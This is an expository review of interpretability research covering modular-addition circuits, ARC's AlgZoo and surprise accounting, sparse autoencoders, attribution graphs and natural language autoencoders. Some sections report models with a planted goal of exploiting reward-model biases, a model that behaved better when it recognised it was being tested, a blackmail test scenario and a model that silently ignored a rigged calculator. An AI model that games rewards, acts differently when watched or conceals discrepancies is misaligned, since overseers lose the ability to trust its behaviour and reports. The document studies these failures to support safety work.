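A researcher who knew only about the Clock could have mistaken the Pizza network for one. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the Pizza network, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 99% for the Pizza formula. An explanation that is partly right can therefore match most of a network's behaviour while describing the wrong mechanism.

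According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), the two algorithms are both approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies, for example, that the remainders after division by 3 and by 5 identify any number from 0 to 14. Only 8 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. Each circle in a network similarly narrows the answer to evenly spaced candidates, which are about eight apart at frequency 14 on the 113-hour clock. Only the right answer is a good candidate on every circle. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one at a time, also learns to add with waves.

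So researchers can find an algorithm that applies to several designs if they describe it abstractly enough. But they can also miss things in networks they have already studied. A paper listed by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, re-examines networks trained on a broader class of operations that includes addition on a clock. It describes structure that two earlier explanations missed, and presents its own explanation only as more complete than those.

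### How to tell whether an explanation is complete

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical methods for making AI safe, published *AlgZoo* in January 2026 to show how far researchers are from fully understanding neural networks. AlgZoo is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, each trained on a simple task that any modern language model can do. ARC thinks the field has spent too little effort on "fully understanding slightly complex models" compared with partly understanding very complex ones.

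ARC needed a definition of full understanding that didn't depend on whether anyone felt they understood. Its definition starts from what it calls a mechanistic estimate, an estimate of a network's accuracy deduced from the network's weights. People usually measure accuracy by running the network on a random sample of inputs and assuming that it does equally well on the rest, but a mechanistic estimate can't rely on that assumption. It can still be very crude. If a network has to choose one of ten positions, "10% accurate" is a mechanistic estimate that requires no analysis.

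A researcher at ARC admits that the organisation has no clear definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example from arithmetic. Suppose we want to know what share of the numbers up to 2^30, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. We check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 do. Sampling alone gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimate might start from the assumption that the numbers are evenly split and unrelated to each other. Under that assumption, the 1,000 results give no information about the other numbers, so the estimate stays extremely close to 50%, which is right. If the assumption had been wrong, the estimate could have been terrible. ARC hopes that whenever such an assumption fails, some structure explains why, and that accounting for it will correct the estimate.

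ARC accepts estimates instead of proofs because it considers proofs unworkable for large networks. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others had tried to prove how accurately a small transformer finds the largest of several numbers. They could prove its exact accuracy by checking every input, but that proof was very long. When they shortened it using what they knew about the network's structure, it guaranteed a lower accuracy. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) traces this loss to the many small interactions inside a network that have nothing to do with its task. A proof has to allow for their worst possible combined effect, while an estimate can assume that they mostly cancel out unless someone finds a reason they wouldn't. ARC's estimates for the same network were much closer to its true accuracy than the guarantees from the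 shorter proofs.

ARC judges a mechanistic estimate in two ways. One is to compare it with sampling and ask which gets closer to the true accuracy for the same amount of computation. The other, surprise accounting, is stricter, and ARC uses it to define full understanding. It measures how surprising the network's performance remains once someone has explained it, and adds the number of coincidences that the explanation itself relies on:

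total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Both are measured in bits. An event with a probability of one half carries one bit of surprise, and an event with a probability of one quarter carries two.

ARC illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. It has eight yes-or-no inputs, so there are 256 possible combinations, and it outputs "true" for all of them. With no explanation, this is as surprising as 256 coins all landing heads, which is 256 bits of surprise. But the last gate is an OR, which outputs "true" for three of its four possible input combinations. Given that fact, the surprise falls to log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits per output, or about 106.25 bits for all 256. Stating the fact takes one bit, because the gate could have been an AND, so the total is 107.25 bits.

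The best explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other. Wherever one half has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates follow a matching pattern. The last gate therefore computes "something or its opposite", which is always true. This explanation takes 1 bit for the last gate, 15 for the pattern of NOT gates and 7 for the pairs of ANDs and ORs. It leaves no surprise about the outputs, so they add no bits and the total is 23.

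ARC says that people fully understand a trained network when the total surprise is as low as the number of bits of optimisation used to choose it. For instance, if training in effect picks one setting out of about a million equally likely ones, it supplies 20 bits. An explanation with a much higher total must have missed some structure. By the same standard, it is acceptable to explain a network as a table of memorised answers when no other explanation has a lower total.

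The count is partly subjective because it depends on which gates we consider possible. Specifying the last gate takes one bit if it had to be either an AND or an OR, but it would take more if the list of possible gates were longer, and there is no agreed rule for choosing the list. The number of bits that training supplies is also hard to measure, so in practice ARC has to judge whether the two totals plausibly match.

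### Ten parameters

The AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list. They read the list one number at a time. At each step, every neuron computes a weighted sum of the new number and all the neurons' previous values, and replaces a negative sum with zero. After the last number, the network scores each position and chooses the one with the highest score.

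The smallest network has two neurons and ten weights. Its lists contain only two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second-largest is the smaller one. ARC built a perfect version of this network by hand, in which one neuron ends with the amount by which x₁ exceeds x₀, and the other with the amount by which x₀ exceeds x₁. If x₀ is 3 and x₁ is 5, the neurons end at 2 and 0, and the network correctly chooses the first position.

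The trained network's weights are less tidy. But after each of the two numbers, each neuron is either on or off, and for all inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off, the network follows the same simple formula. The score for the second position minus the score for the first is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive. If we draw x₀ on the horizontal axis and x₁ on the vertical axis, the plane divides into six slices that meet at the centre, and each slice has its own values of a₀ and a₁. In four of the slices, one number is always larger than the other, and the network always gives the right answer.

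All the mistakes therefore come from the two slices that contain the line x₀ = x₁. The network would make no mistakes there if a₀ and a₁ were equal, and they are equal to within about 1 part in 2,048 (2^11). The network changes its answer where a₀x₀ = a₁x₁, and this line is tilted away from x₀ = x₁ by about 1/4,096 of a radian. The mistakes lie in the two thin wedges between the lines, one on each side of the centre, which together span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full circle is 2π radians, and ARC's random inputs are equally likely to lie in any direction, so the error rate should be about 1 in 2π × 2,048, or 1 in 13,000. This is very close to the rate ARC measured. The calculation takes a handful of steps, while getting as close by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs of the network.

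The explanation relies on these observations:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1
- 4 bits for which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of the four slices without mistakes
- 22 bits for the near-equality of a₀ and a₁ in the other two slices, at 11 bits each

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks training plausibly had to supply about this many bits, since the network's accuracy depends on a₀ and a₁ being nearly equal. ARC is therefore "relatively comfortable" saying it fully understands this network.

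### From 32 parameters to 432

ARC got this result by checking every slice, which quickly becomes infeasible because the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that lists them all would soon contain more bits than the weights.

The next network ARC describes has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input, and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC shortened the work by finding approximate symmetries, so that one calculation could cover several regions. The estimate was about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it "more-or-less" has a full understanding, but is less sure than with the ten-parameter network. ARC also learned enough to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

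ARC then put substantial effort into a network with 16 neurons and 432 weights, which takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. The network was too complicated to explain by checking regions, even using symmetries, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role.

Neurons 2 and 4 together track the largest number so far, with little influence from the others. At each step, neuron 2 takes the sum of their two previous values, which is the previous maximum. Neuron 4 takes the amount by which the new number exceeds that maximum, or zero if it doesn't. Suppose the list starts 3, 8, 5. After the 3, the neurons hold 0 and 3. After the 8, they hold 3 and 5, and after the 5 they hold 8 and 0. Their sum is always the largest number so far (or zero, if every number has been negative).

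Neuron 7 holds the difference between this record and the latest number. Neurons 6 and 1 do something similar, but each leaves out one of the recent numbers when computing the record. This helps to find the second-largest number, which is the lowest maximum that results from leaving out one number. In the list 3, 8, 5, 6, leaving out the 8 reduces the maximum to 6, while leaving out any other number keeps it at 8.

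ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of the "leave-one-out" maximums and is right 99% of the time. But this network needs 22 neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must do at least part of the job differently. ARC also couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to any in the handmade one. ARC had written a good program for the task without finding out how the trained network does it, and Segerie's proposal to rewrite a language model carries the same risk.

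ARC stopped there because most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, so it couldn't study them in small groups. Its descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more for neurons that depend on several others. ARC couldn't turn what it knew into a good estimate of the network's accuracy. It asked others to try, and said that matching sampling on this network would be a major breakthrough, even without full understanding.

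### Readers' attempts

Two readers attempted the challenge in the comments under *AlgZoo*. One of them studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found a formula that predicts their values from the largest number so far, the second-largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. It explained 99.2% of the variation overall, but only about 95% for some groups of inputs. The reader only partly understood how the weights produce this pattern, had not looked at ten of the neurons, and did not know how the network stores the position of the second-largest number.

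The other reader, Martin Keane, got further. Keane found that ablating almost any neuron made the network much less accurate, so an explanation can't leave out most of them. In Keane's description, the neurons' combined values move along a spiral as the network reads the list, and the output weights convert the final angle into a position. A smaller adjustment, about a quarter of the size, encodes whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest.

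Keane also found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are replaced with zero. This made its behaviour easier to study, but it also means that the network's mistakes, which make up 4.7% of its answers on ordinary lists, must be due to the other eight numbers. An explanation that covers only the two largest numbers therefore accounts for why the network is usually right but isn't enough to predict how often it is wrong.

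When asked to turn the description into a mechanistic estimate, Keane worked out which neurons are on at each step and combined the steps into a single calculation for each of the 90 possible combinations of positions of the two largest numbers. Keane wasn't sure that this was what ARC had asked for, and it did not estimate the accuracy. Nobody seems to have published a solution since, although the network has only 432 weights and performs a task that a child could learn. Few people appear to have tried, so this isn't strong evidence that the network can't be explained.

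ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates the average output of a network with random weights. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method was more accurate than sampling with the same number of arithmetic operations, and it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth as many. It could also estimate the probability of events too rare to show up in a sample that used the same amount of computation. But the method starts by assuming that the activations follow bell curves and then corrects for small deviations. Training can make other deviations important, and ARC does not yet have a general way to find them. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) reports some progress on trained networks, but only on those with two layers.

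The ARC researcher who gave the example about prime factors wrote in 2026 that the organisation didn't fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". ARC also doubts that the finished weights will always be enough to find the structure. If a network were scrambled as thoroughly as cryptography can scramble a program, nobody could recover its structure by analysing it afterwards. ARC therefore plans to record the structure as training creates it. Even if this works, it won't help explain networks trained without such a record.

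In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director separates whether explanations exist from whether people can find them. The director argues that mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of a computation, and that neural networks are more complex than those computations but not different in kind. The director thinks it very likely that even the largest models have a good explanation. But ARC is also betting that explaining a behaviour isn't much harder than producing it by training, and the director puts the chances of that at "less than 50-50".

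### Circuits that are simple because of how a network was trained

Most researchers have an easier goal than ARC does. They try to explain one behaviour of a language model and test the explanation by ablation. The best-known example is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. The model should complete "John and Mary went shopping. John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In outline, some attention heads detect that "John" has appeared twice, others make the model less likely to choose that name, and a third group copies the remaining name.

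The circuit is complicated even though the idea behind it is simple. It contains over two dozen attention heads, and Leo Gao points out in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that each head has 64 channels, which makes more than 1,500 in total. The circuit also leaves out the layers that process each position separately. Different language models can also complete such sentences in different ways. Sun and Toneva cite earlier studies in which two sizes of GPT-2 used the same circuit, while a family of models called Pythia used a different one. Their own measure of whether two networks work alike gave average scores of 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but only 0.13 between them.

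In 2025, Gao's team at OpenAI found much smaller circuits by training transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao reports that about half a dozen channels and neurons can account for behaviours roughly as complex as choosing between two names. Gao also reports that a person can often fully understand one of these circuits in a day.

The test was also slightly stricter. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit with average values, they usually take the averages from sentences of the same kind. In the example above, those averages could still contain information that the model should output a name. Gao's team averaged over the whole range of text the model was trained on, which removes most such information.

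The team trained the sparse models specifically to be readable, so these results do not show that researchers have become much better at explaining ordinary models. Gao acknowledges this in a footnote but guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to an ordinary one for a narrow range of inputs. Gao reports that neurons and connections picked at random from the sparse models are generally much harder to interpret than those in the published circuits, so even in these models the team has explained only a few behaviours, not the whole network. Gao next aims to produce a readable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, but accepts that sparse training cannot by itself produce models as capable as the most advanced ones.

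By the strictest standards, nobody has fully explained even a single behaviour. Gao wrote in December 2025 that every existing technique gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can think of. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test than the one Gao's team used. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. For instance, if a head records only which name was repeated, its activations from any other sentence in which John is repeated should work just as well.

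If every explanation scores zero on a measure, the measure can't show which ones are better, so researchers use weaker measures and gradually make them stricter. Gao thinks this is a healthy way to make progress, but that the field gives people too little credit for it. A result that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than the previous one.

### Whether ARC's standard is too strict

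To meet ARC's standard for the Linux kernel, someone would have to predict from the source code how often the kernel crashes under a given workload, at least as accurately as they could by running it with the same amount of computing. Kernel developers can't do this. They find out how reliable the kernel is by running it, and often miss bugs for months or years. Biologists would also fail to meet the standard for the minimal cell, since they had to grow it to find out whether it would live and how fast it would divide.

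A network can therefore fail ARC's test and still be understood as well as a kernel or a cell. But the 432-parameter network is understood less well than either, even by the easier standard of how many of its parts have a known function. ARC could say what 5 of the network's 16 neurons do (31%). Biologists had at least a plausible specific function for 68% of the minimal cell's genes, and kernel developers can say what nearly every function in their code is for. The comparison is rough, and Keane and the other reader have since described more of the neurons. Still, a kernel does thousands of different jobs and a cell has to keep itself alive, whereas this network only has to find the second-largest of ten numbers, which a programmer could do in a few lines of code that can be proved always to work.

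ARC has a good reason to ask for a fuller understanding than kernel developers can manage. It wants to know how likely a network is to do something disastrous that has never happened in testing, and knowing what most of the parts do wouldn't be enough to work that out. Finding the cause of a mistake that has already happened takes much less understanding, as when kernel developers trace a crash.

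In another respect, the standard may be too lenient. A mechanistic estimate is a number, and a computer might calculate it by a method that no person could follow. ARC accepts this and calls its approach ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not "interpretability". If the approach succeeds, people might learn how often a network will fail without learning how the network works.

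## How much of a large language model has been explained

A commercial language model has billions of weights and performs many tasks, so researchers can't study it the way ARC studied its small networks, which only find the second-largest number in a list. Instead, they look for features in the model's activations, trace how a few of these lead to one answer, and test the result by changing the features. By late 2026 they had partly explained many particular answers and traced some faults to causes developers could fix, but they still had no good way to measure how much they were missing.

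### Splitting activations into features

If a network stores more features than it has neurons, researchers can't read the features directly from the neurons. They usually separate the features with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a small number of parts.

Let h be the list of activations at one layer. The autoencoder has n features, usually many more than h has numbers, and each feature i has a direction dᵢ of length 1. The autoencoder first computes a strength fᵢ for each feature by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in h, adding a constant, and replacing a negative result with zero. It then combines the directions according to their strengths:

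ĥ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed list of constants. Over a very large number of activations, training adjusts all these weights, constants and directions to make the following total as small as possible:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term penalises a poor copy of h. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

The earlier example of three features that share two neurons shows why this can work. When only the second feature is present, the neurons' values are −0.5 and 0.87. An autoencoder whose directions ran along the neurons' axes would need strengths of 0.5 and 0.87, or 1.37 in total. One that had learned the feature's real direction would need a single strength of 1. The penalty therefore favours the real directions, even though they are not supplied in training.

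The directions come without names. To name one, a person or an AI system reads the passages on which it is most active and guesses what they have in common. By mid-2024, researchers were doing this for models with billions of parameters.

Barez and colleagues discuss several known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some features never become active, and others are duplicates. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several narrower ones, so the number of features depends partly on the size somebody chose. Features can also have gaps. One that seems to stand for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short" because a separate feature for that word activates instead. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations but with different random starting values also find partly different features. Two biologists with different microscopes see the same cells, so this last fault is evidence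 against the idea that the features current tools find are the cells of a network.

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from a test of whether the features were useful in practice. The team compared two ways of detecting harmful requests, including kinds that differed from the examples used to build the detectors. One used sparse autoencoders, and the other used linear probes, which find the direction in the activations that best separates harmful examples from harmless ones. The probes did better and needed much less computation. If the autoencoders had recovered the units that the model really uses, detectors built from those units should have worked at least as well as the probes on unfamiliar requests, so the features seem to lose or scatter some of the information. This was only one kind of task, and a probe can find only what somebody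 already knows to look for, but the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

### Tracing one answer

A list of active features doesn't show how one leads to another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced these connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They used attribution graphs, which are diagrams of the steps from one prompt to one word of output. The method has five steps:

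1. Train a replacement for the model's ordinary neurons. A sparse autoencoder only describes activations, whereas the replacement learns to do the neurons' work. The team's version has 30 million features, of which few are active at a time.
2. Run the real model on a prompt and copy two things from it. One is its attention patterns, which set how much information each position in the text takes from earlier positions. The other is an error term wherever the replacement's values differ from the model's. With these added, the replacement gives the same output as the model on that prompt.
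3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. Since the attention patterns are now fixed, a contribution is just the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant.
4. Delete the features and connections that hardly affect the output, then group the remaining features by meaning. People do the grouping by hand.
5. Change the features in the real model and check whether the effects match the graph.

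The graph for the earlier Dallas question contains the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. In the most convincing test, the team ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find features for California. When they then ran the original prompt with those features in place of the Texas ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

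This is strong evidence that the model uses Texas as an intermediate step. But the graph also has connections directly from Dallas to Austin, so the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut. This arrangement is a feed-forward loop, the same motif that Alon counted in *E. coli*.

Lindsey and colleagues also found a form of planning. When asked for a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at that point, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined.

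The graphs gave the team satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure doesn't measure how much of the model they explained, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying. The published examples come from the successes, and even these examples reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Some of the gaps come from the second step, because nobody can interpret the error terms. In one test, the researchers asked the model for a program to steal passwords, disguising the request with odd spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost every node on the disguised words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace what had led to the refusal.

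The method also doesn't explain attention patterns, which it only copies. For example, the team gave the model a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C, and it correctly chose B. The graph shows that information from option B led to the answer, but it doesn't answer the more important question of why the model attended to B more than to A or C.

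The replacement can also compute the right output differently from the model, like the two pocket calculators that get 24 in different ways. Experiments on the real model only partly guard against this, because they test a few paths in each graph. Lindsey and colleagues report "massive complexity" behind even simple responses, and warn that there is a very significant chance their method would miss a computation that matters for safety.

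### Parts that make up for one another

When researchers remove part of a model, other parts sometimes take over its work, which is called self-repair. An early example comes from the circuit in GPT-2 small that completes "John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues switched off all the heads they had identified as copying the correct name, but the model's preference for that name fell by only about 5% because other heads, which normally contribute little, had begun to copy it. Google DeepMind researchers later found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair can develop without that kind of training.

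An apparent backup can also have a simpler cause. Lindsey and colleagues often found features near the output that make the word the model is about to produce less likely, including one that discourages "Austin". They suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Suppose one part of a network adds 10 to the score for "Austin", and a later part subtracts 40% of whatever score it receives, leaving 6. Removing the first part lowers the score by only 6, because the subtraction disappears too. A researcher would therefore underestimate the first part's contribution by 40%, even though no other part has taken over its job.

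Researchers can remove several parts together to expose real backups, but they have to guess which parts. Ablation is more informative when it does change the behaviour, as it did with Dallas and Texas.

### What developers have done with partial explanations

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a version of the model that Anthropic had trained to have a secret goal. The goal was to get high scores from reward models, which rate answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One feature for these biases was active in all 100 short conversations tested, whatever the topic. The feature was active in only one case when the team gave the model the same questions without the conversation format.

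The hidden goal affected many answers. For instance, the model often followed a poem with an unrequested rhyme about the poem itself. Suppressing the features related to the biases cut the probability of such a rhyme from about 48% to 12%. The model also recommended chocolate as an ingredient for soup. The graph showed that the bias features contributed only weakly to this, and that training had also created a stronger tendency to suggest chocolate in any recipe. Removing only the features for the hidden goal might therefore leave some of the unwanted behavior in place.

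Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, are a more practical case. When the model recognised that it was being tested, its measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. When researchers suppressed the internal representations of that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. Without this experiment, developers could have taken the 0% as evidence that the model would behave equally well in real use. The 8% isn't a good estimate of real behaviour either, because it depends on what the researchers suppressed and how strongly, and the suppression may have had other effects. But the researchers could learn that the 0% was unreliable without a full account of the model.

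A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describes a way to find internal signs of this kind without choosing them in advance. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations at a given layer would affect the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later, and averaged the effects over a thousand texts. They can then list the words that any activation makes the model more likely to use. In some safety tests the list included "fake" and "fictional", and removing the matching representations could make the model behave maliciously when it otherwise had not. In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick".

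Most of the model's features lie outside the space that this method covers. The method can only find concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. When the researchers suppressed the whole space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at complex reasoning. So the method seems to cover a part of the model that is very important for reasoning, but to miss most of what the model does automatically.

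Barez and colleagues ask in their November 2026 survey whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They think it is still unclear whether current methods can catch the crucial failures that outside testing misses. Sonnet 4.5 is an encouraging case, but the researchers who studied it already suspected what they were looking for.

### Descriptions in plain English

In May 2026, Anthropic published *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues), which describes a method for producing readable sentences about an activation. The method starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The other, the reconstructor, receives only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation.

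The copies can't do this at first, so the team starts by training them on example summaries. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, reads passages of text and summarises what a language model might be processing at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to do the reverse. Training then rewards the verbaliser for the descriptions that most help the reconstructor. The reconstructor would score 0 if it always guessed the average activation and 1 if its reconstructions were perfect. The finished systems score between 0.6 and 0.8.

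The descriptions led the team to a real fault in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. Long before such an answer began, the descriptions repeatedly described the user as probably a native Russian speaker. The team guessed that some training data paired questions translated into English with answers still in the original language, and they found such pairs when they looked.

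In another case, the team gave the model a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, it had worked out the answer before using the calculator. An attribution graph supported this, because features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still processing the question. The agreement between two quite different methods makes this explanation more credible than either method would alone.

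The team also tested whether editing a description would change the model's behaviour. For the poem about the carrot, they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. They then added the difference between the two to the model's own activations at the line break. When they added it at high enough strength, Opus 4.6 stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and often chose "mouse" or "house" instead, but the edit worked only about half the time and some of the lines made little sense.

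The method can find signs that a model recognises a test, as the experiment on Sonnet 4.5 did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such signs in 16 sets of test transcripts from Opus 4.6. In 10 sets, the descriptions mentioned testing in more than 5% of the transcripts, and in 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned it. The descriptions also mentioned testing in 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) of ordinary programming work, both of which were about designing tests. But in a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, the descriptions mentioned testing less often than the model's own output did, partly because the team had sampled only 50 positions from each long response.

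The verbaliser generates about 500 tokens for a single activation, so it is impractical to describe every position in a transcript of more than about 10,000 tokens. The transcripts that developers audit are often longer than that.

### Whether the descriptions are true

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that the descriptions often contain false details. A description of a text about Korean history might name a source that the text never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, as are claims that recur at several neighbouring positions. The team therefore treats the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

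In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. They had an AI judge compare each claim in the systems' descriptions with the text the model had been reading. Between 76% and 93% of the claims had no support in the text or contradicted it. For example, one text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description contained the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

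Yet the descriptions were useful. A judge who saw only the description correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about the text, and picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. A claim the text doesn't support may still be true of the model's internal state, for instance if it concerns what the model is about to write. But the invented names were wrong, and a reader without the original text couldn't have known that.

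It isn't clear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages became more common as the reconstruction improved.

They also found that the training can fail to reward true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "it is horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the reconstructor's best guess. Lek and colleagues changed the training to reward descriptions for narrowing down the possibilities. This limited the growth in unsupported claims and kept most of the gains in usefulness.

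Even a perfect reconstruction score cannot show that a description is true. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves this by considering a verbaliser that consistently swaps the words "rabbit" and "mouse" and a reconstructor that swaps them back before rebuilding the activation. Every score would stay the same, but people who read the descriptions would mistake rabbits for mice and mice for rabbits. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, similarly argue that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation and still explain it wrongly, just as the nickname "Tiny" can identify a very tall man.

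Denamganaï also tested how much the descriptions help a reader tell true accounts of a conversation from false ones. For each conversation, an AI system wrote a short true account and several false ones that changed one or two details, and a judge had to pick the true one. On a scale where 0 means no better than with shuffled evidence and 100% is perfect, a judge given the descriptions scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other. Given the conversation itself, the same judge scored 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation they came from.

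People who have the conversation don't need a description of it, so Denamganaï also tried a question that people couldn't answer from the conversation alone. The prompt contained a hint at the answer to a multiple-choice question, and the judge had to say whether the hint had caused the model's answer. Denamganaï checked this by running the model again without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. The two models had only 7 and 12 billion parameters, and descriptions of larger models may be better, but a method meant to reveal hidden causes should be able to find this one.

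Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested the descriptions on behaviour that nobody had planted. In one of their cases, Google's model Gemma-3-27B had to explain some code containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

randomNum(10, 2) adds 2 to a whole number from 0 to 9, so it returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma wrongly gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed max and min to a and b, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

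The researchers collected many such cases and asked another AI system to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They compared its predictions from the transcript alone with its predictions when it also had one of three interpretability tools: a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder, or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the tools improved the predictions. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the changes that mattered.

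These tools have done better at finding deliberately planted goals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a model with the same kind of secret goal that Lindsey's team had studied. Agents with natural language autoencoders could find the goal without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. But the verbaliser had an advantage because it began as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had also learned about the supposed biases. A planted goal may also leave unusually clear traces. Results from ordinary behaviour are probably a better guide to how much these tools add when nobody knows what to look for.

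### AI systems as interpretability researchers

One person would need about 250 years to read 30 million features, so using AI systems is an obvious alternative. In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. OpenAI scored each label by having GPT-4 use it to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token of some text. Only about 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Features are a fairer test of this method than neurons that respond to several unrelated things. But even a perfect score would show only that a label predicts when a feature is active, and not how the feature affects the output.

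The search for circuits is now largely automatic as well. *MechRL* (2026) trains AI agents to do this search, which can involve tens of thousands of connections, but it doesn't automate working out what each component computes.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tried to automate that job. They used 84 of Gupta and colleagues' small networks, whose circuits are known. An agent observes a component, guesses what it does, and tests the guess by intervening. The most accurate agent chose the right type of function, out of five, for 79% of the 163 components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common type. Another agent correctly described the whole network's task in 83% of cases. Detailed descriptions of the components were less accurate, and the best average score was 0.59 out of 1.

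The stronger agents usually started with a sensible guess and went wrong when testing it. Some planned incomplete tests, and others wrote code that failed or never resolved the question. In one case study, an agent correctly explained 8 of 10 components in a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary trained model.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on six previously explained circuits in ordinary language models. The agent's explanations seemed competitive with those researchers had published. But the model behind the agent showed signs of having memorized at least one published circuit, and it could guess others from superficial clues. An AI system that received a fixed set of results and designed no experiments did about as well as the agent. These findings make it hard to know how much either system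 had discovered.

The published explanations used to grade the agent weren't entirely reliable either. Researchers had described one attention head in a small model as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked it on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

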